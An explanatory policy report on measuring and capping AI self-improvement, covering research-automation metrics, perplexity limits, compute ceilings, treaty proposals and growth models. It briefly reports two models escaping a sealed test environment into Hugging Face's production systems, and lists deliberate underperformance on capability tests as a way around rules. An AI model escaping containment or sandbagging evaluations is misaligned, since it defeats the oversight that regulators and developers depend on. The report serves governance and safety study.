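# Measuring AI research progress in order to limit AI self-improvement

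## What a cap on AI self-improvement would have to measure

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion", according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The process now exists in partial form, as Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached) use their newest systems to help make the next ones. Some of these developers' leaders have asked for a limit on how fast the process may go.

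A cap on AI self-improvement needs a number, because a company that agrees to slow down will want to know exactly what it has promised and how to tell whether its competitors are keeping the same promise. Nobody can measure self-improvement directly, so any rule has to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

### What AI already does in AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four steps. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. They run the experiments, often across many machines, then analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

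AI contributes unevenly to these steps. It does most in experiment design, where coding agents write and debug software and generate training data. Toner and colleagues report that one company employee told the workshop he had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. In analysis, AI draws charts and picks out patterns across many experiments. Large training jobs need constant monitoring and quick repairs, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with this. When they wrote in March 2026, there was also little evidence on how well AI helps with research ideas. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. By November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was crediting AI with meaningful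 design contributions to the company's 2026 models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

None of this is full automation, in which no human takes part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that Anthropic's research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through work AI did alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human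 intervention but might be able to "in the near future".

The workshop participants saw two dangers in automating AI research further. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to each new capability. Both dangers grow with the degree of automation. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where the companies dislike the effects.

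### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the letter asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply Mowshowitz also quotes, thought it was far too soft and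 doubted that "security measures" would help once self-improvement began in earnest.

The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed shortly before, in which two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the alarm this caused inside the companies.

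Amodei, who had signed the letter, went beyond it in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities now. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps:

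1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

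Amodei also addressed the objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks it was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that it no longer holds.

The letter does not specify a quantity to measure. The think tank IFP, which examined the letter's claims in August 2026, found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies and warned that slowing AI also causes harms, including delayed cures and lost economic growth. The size of these harms depends on what a rule measures.

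### Inputs, process and outputs

A rule can limit what goes into AI research, how the research happens, or what comes out.

Inputs include compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run AI), staff, and the AI models that help with the research. Anthropic's waiting period, a delay before a new model may be used to improve later ones, restricts the use of these models. The process is the share of the work that AI does, as seen, for example, in how researchers spend their hours or how often a high-stakes decision rests on an AI system's judgement. Outputs are the capabilities of the finished models.

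AI progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, Infobae reports. If that is right, a rule that only held compute growth to its old rate might have detected nothing unusual in the year when the pace nearly doubled.

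A process measure can also overstate acceleration. If AI writes all the code but humans still have to choose the research programmes, the human step limits the speed, and the AI share can climb towards 100% without progress accelerating much. Toner and colleagues describe this as one of several possible futures, and they doubt that early data will be enough to distinguish between them. Outputs are the closest measure of the harm people fear, but they can only be measured once the model exists.

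### Levels and rates, caps and triggers

A level is the value of a quantity at one moment, and a rate is how fast that value changes. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 illustrate the difference.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then test it on text they held back from training, and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to an even choice among about 2.7 tokens, and a score of 0.76 to one among about 2.1.

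In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and that the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

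A cap on the level would stop a developer at the same point however quickly it got there. A cap on the rate could have started to constrain developers in February 2026, but it would not limit the level they eventually reach. Of the two companies' proposals, Pachocki's asks developers to commit to common limits on the level and not to cross them until they have better ways of monitoring AI behaviour, while the second step of Amodei's concerns the rate.

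Limiting the rate of progress is also difficult because a rate needs a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Under a rule that forbade more than a doubling, Anthropic could therefore be anywhere from comfortably inside the limit to far over it.

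A trigger is a value at which a duty begins, such as a duty to run a safety test or to pause. IFP proposes something of this sort, with thresholds for the riskiest automated research beyond which companies have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Measurement error does less harm with a trigger than with a cap, at least where the duty is light, because a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary safety test instead of stopping a training run.

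### Five tests for any candidate

A cap that binds rivals must limit a quantity whose definition they agree on, which they can check without giving away secrets and can't easily game. The quantity must also give early enough warning and be closely tied to the danger.

It is hard to agree on what counts as AI research. Chan and colleagues include safety research, while Toner and colleagues count only work that improves capabilities, including the design of better hardware. A company that automated only its safety team would have some automation under the first definition and none under the second. Measures of output also disagree. IFP points out that in August 2026 Anthropic's own benchmarking placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

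*Checking without giving away secrets* proved difficult in METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement defending the redactions on the ground that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second concern is hard to dismiss, because a fully public check on self-improvement could speed it up. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to auditors or governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would be useful to a government, but a company could not use them to identify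 which of its rivals had cheated.

*Gaming* a measure means changing its value without changing what it is meant to measure. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought and partly because one person's speed is not the same as the company's, Infobae reports. The answers would be even less reliable if a high figure could halt the next training run, because employees who knew this would have a reason to give a low one.

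Toner and colleagues note that benchmarks can give early warning because a model has an ability before people put it to use, whereas company records lag behind events. For example, a company could sideline its researchers well before it dismissed any of them, so hiring records would show the change late. But the workshop organisers knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting research strategy, so evidence on the hardest steps might arrive only shortly before full automation.

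The *link to the danger* may be the easiest test to forget, since a measure can be precise without tracking what people fear. Chan and colleagues distinguish the extent of automation from the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and leaving detailed logs of what was done. A cap on the share of work that AI does would limit automation equally in both cases.

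Perplexity does well on early warning but badly on gaming. A developer can measure it on the pretrained model, before any further training and long before release. But chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises capability without lowering perplexity. OpenAI's own post lists this as a weakness, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving the pretrained model and put all its effort into improving the reasoning.

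The definition is not settled either, since OpenAI measures on its own private code, while other companies use different data and split text into tokens differently. A shared public test set would make the results comparable, but developers could then train on it. Still, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

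### Companies and states

How strict the tests need to be depends on who the rivals are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem in its title. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would rather slow down together. But companies in one country share a government, and IFP thinks domestic limits may be enforceable today without new technology because the threat of legal action can back them. A number from a company's internal records might then be enough, provided an auditor can see it and a false report has legal consequences. Companies mainly need protection for their trade secrets and assurance that coordinating with competitors is legal.

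A government that suspects a rival state of cheating has no higher court to turn to, and it has little reason to believe an audit by the rival's own institutions. IFP points to nuclear arms control, where countries often needed a way to verify an agreement before they would sign it. It judges that an international deal on AI today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. That favours measuring things that leave a physical trace, such as chips and electricity, over anything that exists only in a company's files. Undeclared data centres are also a bigger problem between states than among companies under one legal system. Meters in declared data centres can't detect them, and IFP would have intelligence agencies look for them.

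## Theory: when AI-assisted research speeds itself up

AI models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to self-improvement, such as bigger budgets or more chips, and a cap on the overall rate of progress would not distinguish these from self-improvement. Several theorists have tried to isolate the part of progress that speeds itself up. In their theories, each improvement in AI's research ability makes the next one easier to find, because better AI does more of the research, but also harder to find, because fewer easy ideas remain. Progress speeds itself up when the first effect is larger than the second, and ideally a cap on self-improvement would track the ratio between them.

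### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes this ratio as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Burtsev measures research ability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The terms describe what follows from a small rise in that ability:

- *a*, the recursive gain, is the proportional rise in research productivity that the better AI would bring if nothing got in the way.
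- χ, the operational closure, is the fraction of this gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model.
- σ, the hardening of the frontier, is the proportional fall in research productivity because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Suppose an improvement makes further research 1% harder. The better AI could make research 3% more productive, but half of that is lost on the way to the next model, so R is 1.5. Research ends up about 0.5% faster than before, and the next improvement comes sooner and brings a gain of its own. If the AI could make research only 1% more productive, R would be 0.5, research would end up about 0.5% slower, and any extra gain made today would fade over successive generations. The two effects cancel at R = 1, which is why the boundary between speeding up and slowing down lies there.

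Operational closure is easy to confuse with autonomy. A company can have high closure even if people check every AI contribution, as long as they check quickly and well. A fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its results fail in testing. The share of work that AI does is therefore an unreliable guide to R.

Speed is also an unreliable guide to R. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips take a developer through the cycle faster, but they also use up the easy ideas faster, so R stays the same. In one of his simulations, AI's help cuts the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74 even though R never reaches 1. He chose the parameter values for illustration, since existing data do not allow separate estimates of *a*, χ and σ. Still, a rule that kept R below 1 could permit much of the rapid progress that Amodei wants to limit.

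When R is above 1, how fast an advantage grows depends on the development cycle, the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. An advantage cannot grow faster than ln(R) divided by the length of this cycle, however much staff and computing power a developer has. If R is 1.2, an advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double with a half-year cycle and at least 3.8 years with a one-year cycle. A waiting period like Anthropic's would lengthen the cycle, so in this model it slows self-amplification but does not bring R closer to 1.

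Burtsev also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's work, R for the pair is 1.1. Each company would pass an inspection of only its internal loop, although together they are over the boundary.

### Elasticities and returns to research

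*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the same boundary using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. They ask how much faster researchers would improve their algorithms if algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) were 1% higher, with human labour and compute unchanged.

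Whether AI-assisted research speeds itself up depends on two effects. The first is the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for more of them, which in most industries is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then do more research. If the two effects add up to more than 1, the growth rate keeps rising without any extra staff or compute. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

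For example, if the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI is 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and growth slows down. In Burtsev's terms, the hardening is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the realised gain is 0.5, so R is about 0.83. The two conditions have the same threshold, because the sum reaches 1 exactly when R does. Neither requires full automation, and full automation would not guarantee that a developer meets them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent the explosion that Good predicted.

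Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI already does all the research and uses a simpler quantity, *r*, the return to research on software. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles (Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Eth and Davidson compared past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster, which would put *r* above 1.

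### Five doublings by hand

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and we assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

With returns of 0.8:

1. Each doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.8) = 2^1.25 ≈ 2.38. Each doubling therefore costs 2.38 times as much research as the one before.
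2. The AI workforce is twice as large as it was one doubling earlier, so the time needed grows by a factor of 2.38 / 2 ≈ 1.19.

With returns of 1.2:

1. The factor is 2^(1/1.2) = 2^0.833 ≈ 1.78, so each doubling costs 1.78 times as much research as the one before.
2. The workforce has again doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of 1.78 / 2 ≈ 0.89.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months, returns of 0.8 | Months, returns of 1.2 |
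|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| Fifth | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| All five | 87.4 | 48.3 |

The two paths are close at first. The first doubling takes the same time on both, and the second differs by less than four months, which anyone working from noisy data could easily miss. After that the paths diverge. With returns of 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 110 months. That can't happen, so returns must fall at some point.

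How far an explosion would go therefore depends on more than *r*. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also account for the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the fundamental limits of computational efficiency. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

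### A first estimate of where the loops stand

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out whether real AI development has crossed the boundary. They rewrite their condition so that the product of three factors must exceed 1.

The first factor is the return to research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. The last factor is the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The remaining factor is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. For the product of the three to exceed 1, this increase must be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

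They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when any benefit was still hard to detect. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the engineers overestimated the benefit, so they conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, although the loops appear to be getting stronger.

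This conclusion is fragile. The estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites range from 1.5 times a year, for small-scale pretraining, to ten times a year for all methods combined. With the tenfold figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% is enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding inference (running AI models to write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. If inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the value of the latest one. In a July 2026 research note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

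### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing population of these systems may spend most of its time waiting for experimental results. How much this slows research depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. When it is above 1, thinking can replace experiments fairly well, and the outcome depends on returns to research, as in the worked example. When it is below 1, the available compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case human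 researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The data support either side of the dispute, depending on how compute is measured. The companies shifted their spending heavily towards compute, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But frontier models also became far larger over those years, and a useful experiment may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the price of one experiment had risen faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean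 that thought can't replace experiments at all.

Neither estimate has solid data behind it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect the result, but a change in the fraction over the decade would. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so the assumption may be badly off. The higher elasticity also depends on how compute is priced. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold for an explosion.

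Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an intermediate case, with an elasticity of exactly 1 and compute given about two thirds of the weight in research. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only about 26%, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. This cuts the effective return to about a third of its original value, which takes Ho and Whitfill's estimate below 1. The worked example's 1.2 would become 0.4. Only a return above 3 would stay above 1 after this reduction. Among the central values of the published estimates that Tadepalli compares, only the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is that high.

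Eth and Davidson reply that a fixed stock of chips does not fix the number of experiments. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so AI researchers could get more and more results out of the same hardware. I think this reply works only if the experiments can stay small. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful for the same compute, so the number of experiments does not rise if they have to keep up with the frontier. The disagreement then depends on whether AI researchers can learn to predict the behaviour of large models from small tests better than people can.

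Cunningham and colleagues raise the related problem that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, progress on fixed compute would eventually stall. But it may instead reflect what researchers were looking for while compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do. There has been no period of fixed compute at the frontier that could show which explanation is right.

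AI research can run short of ideas even when it has enough chips. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. METR found something like this when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but further spending achieved little once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

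Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a broader reason for scepticism in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They dispute the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research, and expect a larger effect from its spread through other kinds of work. They could be right even if AI research does speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its broader, economically useful abilities improve at an ordinary pace. A cap would then restrain a real speed-up that hardly showed in economic statistics.

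All these arguments hold compute fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years, because better AI earns more revenue, which can be spent on chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth when progress in one field of research raises productivity in others. In the version of this condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, feedback from software that is too weak to meet the condition alone can meet it when combined with feedback through revenue, chips and data.

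### Capping the ratio itself

Tadepalli proposes a cap of this kind. He distinguishes two ways AI progress can speed up research. AI can take on a larger share of research tasks (capability), or do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs (efficiency). In his model, a software explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute must be spread across more tasks. A regulator could therefore prevent an explosion by holding the efficiency return at or below 1, however fast capability grew.

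He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, so the cap would have to lower it by only about 6%. But the 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. With data this poor, a regulator could not tell whether a company was well inside the limit or far beyond it.

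The numerator and denominator also come from different data. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling price of running open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) between April 2024 and November 2025, combined with older estimates from training. He estimates growth in research effort from staff numbers at AI companies, mostly since late 2022. A company under such a cap could lower its ratio by hiring, because new staff would raise measured effort before they produced anything. Because the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, the cap could also restrict a company whose self-improvement loop would have stalled anyway for lack of chips.

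The companies hold most of the figures that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to break down their research spending into staff, data, experiments and the running of AI models for research. They found no public data on the last of these. The hardest quantity to measure is the extra research effort that a more capable model brings, which companies cannot read directly from their accounts. A randomised trial could measure it, at some expense. To learn how far compute and labour can replace each other, Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Under a cap, the managers' answers would be as easy to game as Anthropic's Slack polls.

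Tadepalli would first measure how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs together. An outside tester could measure it by repeating the same test on successive models and recording the compute each one used, without learning how the company had reduced it. But this rate would cover only one part of the loop. Burtsev would look for signs that each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next, which takes measurements over several development cycles. By the time a regulator had those measurements, the models that crossed the boundary might already be in use to develop their successors.

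## Computing power as the quantity to cap

Compute is usually the first quantity people propose to cap, because it comes from objects that inspectors can find and count. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible AI treaty, Scher (2025) points out that AI chips are specialised and expensive, and guesses that about three factories worldwide make their processor dies. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that only a handful of firms supply the memory and the lithography machines, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity.

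A developer can work out how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but settle for limiting compute for this reason.

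### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. An inspector can estimate it by multiplying four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × rated speed of one chip × running time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For 16 H100s, each rated at 990 trillion operations a second, running for two weeks at 50% utilisation:

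16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 1,209,600 × 0.5 ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP

Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in around one week, which is true only if the chips run at their full rated speed. At about half that speed, the same 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than six hours.

Inspectors can check the number of chips and the running time fairly easily. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on the developer's software, and a developer that reported half its true utilisation would make the run look half its actual size. Inspectors can also estimate training compute from the model's parameter count multiplied by the amount of training data, since compute is roughly proportional to that product. But this requires access to the model and the data, which developers guard more closely than records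 of their electricity use.

The number format matters too, since chips process less precise numbers faster. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that a developer could not shrink its total by changing the format.

### A ceiling on the size of training runs

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their draft agreement in November 2025. They want to postpone superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforced these limits:

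| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as "reporting but not approval", but the article itself would allow either government to block a developer's medium-sized training run.

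The ceiling was already below the frontier when MIRI proposed it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number to leave a margin for better algorithms. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. The proposal sets a separate limit on further training because anyone can download many of the existing large models. An agreement cannot recall those copies, but it can stop people from making large changes to them.

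Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. This limit supports the training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, since a cluster just under the limit would need four years to reach the ceiling. The coalition could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above the ceiling.

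Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small clusters, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The two governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

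The measure is this drastic because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the other free to advance. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady improvement and sudden jumps. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress at once. An approach that replaced deep learning might need so little compute that the cap on compute would no longer restrict anyone.

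### A rule on how companies divide their compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to the employees' open letter with *How to pace the US frontier*. Under its proposed rule, each US frontier developer would have to spend at least 70% of its total compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for all work on making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI research agents. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

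This rule would still allow far more training than MIRI's ceiling would. If a company has computing power equal to a million H100s, its 5% equals 50,000 H100s, which at 50% utilisation perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is nearly 800 times the largest single run that MIRI would permit. The rule would slow frontier development, but would stop it only if 100% of compute were reserved for customers.

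The 70% share lets companies keep earning money from the models they already have. The 25% share is harder to audit, because most projects are partly safety research and partly capabilities research, and an auditor often can't tell the two apart. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from this share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their best production code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. To limit this problem, AI Futures Project would start the share at about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

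Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how they used their chips. AI Futures Project names several ways around the rule:

- A developer could have an outside company use its models to generate training data and send the data back. On paper this is inference for a customer.
- It could train new models on the records of its customers' conversations.
- It could generate a large stock of training data before a pause took effect and use it afterwards.
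- It could train its models to do badly on the capability tests that the government uses to adjust the shares.

To close the first two loopholes, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks and searching company records for signs of manipulation. Safety research would also produce some insights that make models more capable. In its modelling, the group assumes these insights are equivalent to another 5% of compute, which doubles the effective budget for capabilities.

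The compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows with the company, so a developer that triples its stock of chips triples the compute in its 5%. AI Futures Project also criticizes its own rule because a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are better able to help with safety research. On the other hand, the rule treats every company alike, so it is harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes than a rule based on an assessor's judgement.

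### How a fixed ceiling loosens

A fixed ceiling in FLOP becomes less strict every year because algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP the year before. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ widely.

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3 times a year, from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. That study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the ECI to rate 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. To separate algorithms from compute, it measured how capability rises with compute within families of similar models, then attributed the remaining improvement to better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood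 driver of AI progress* reports the paper's main result as 6 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50 depending on the model family.

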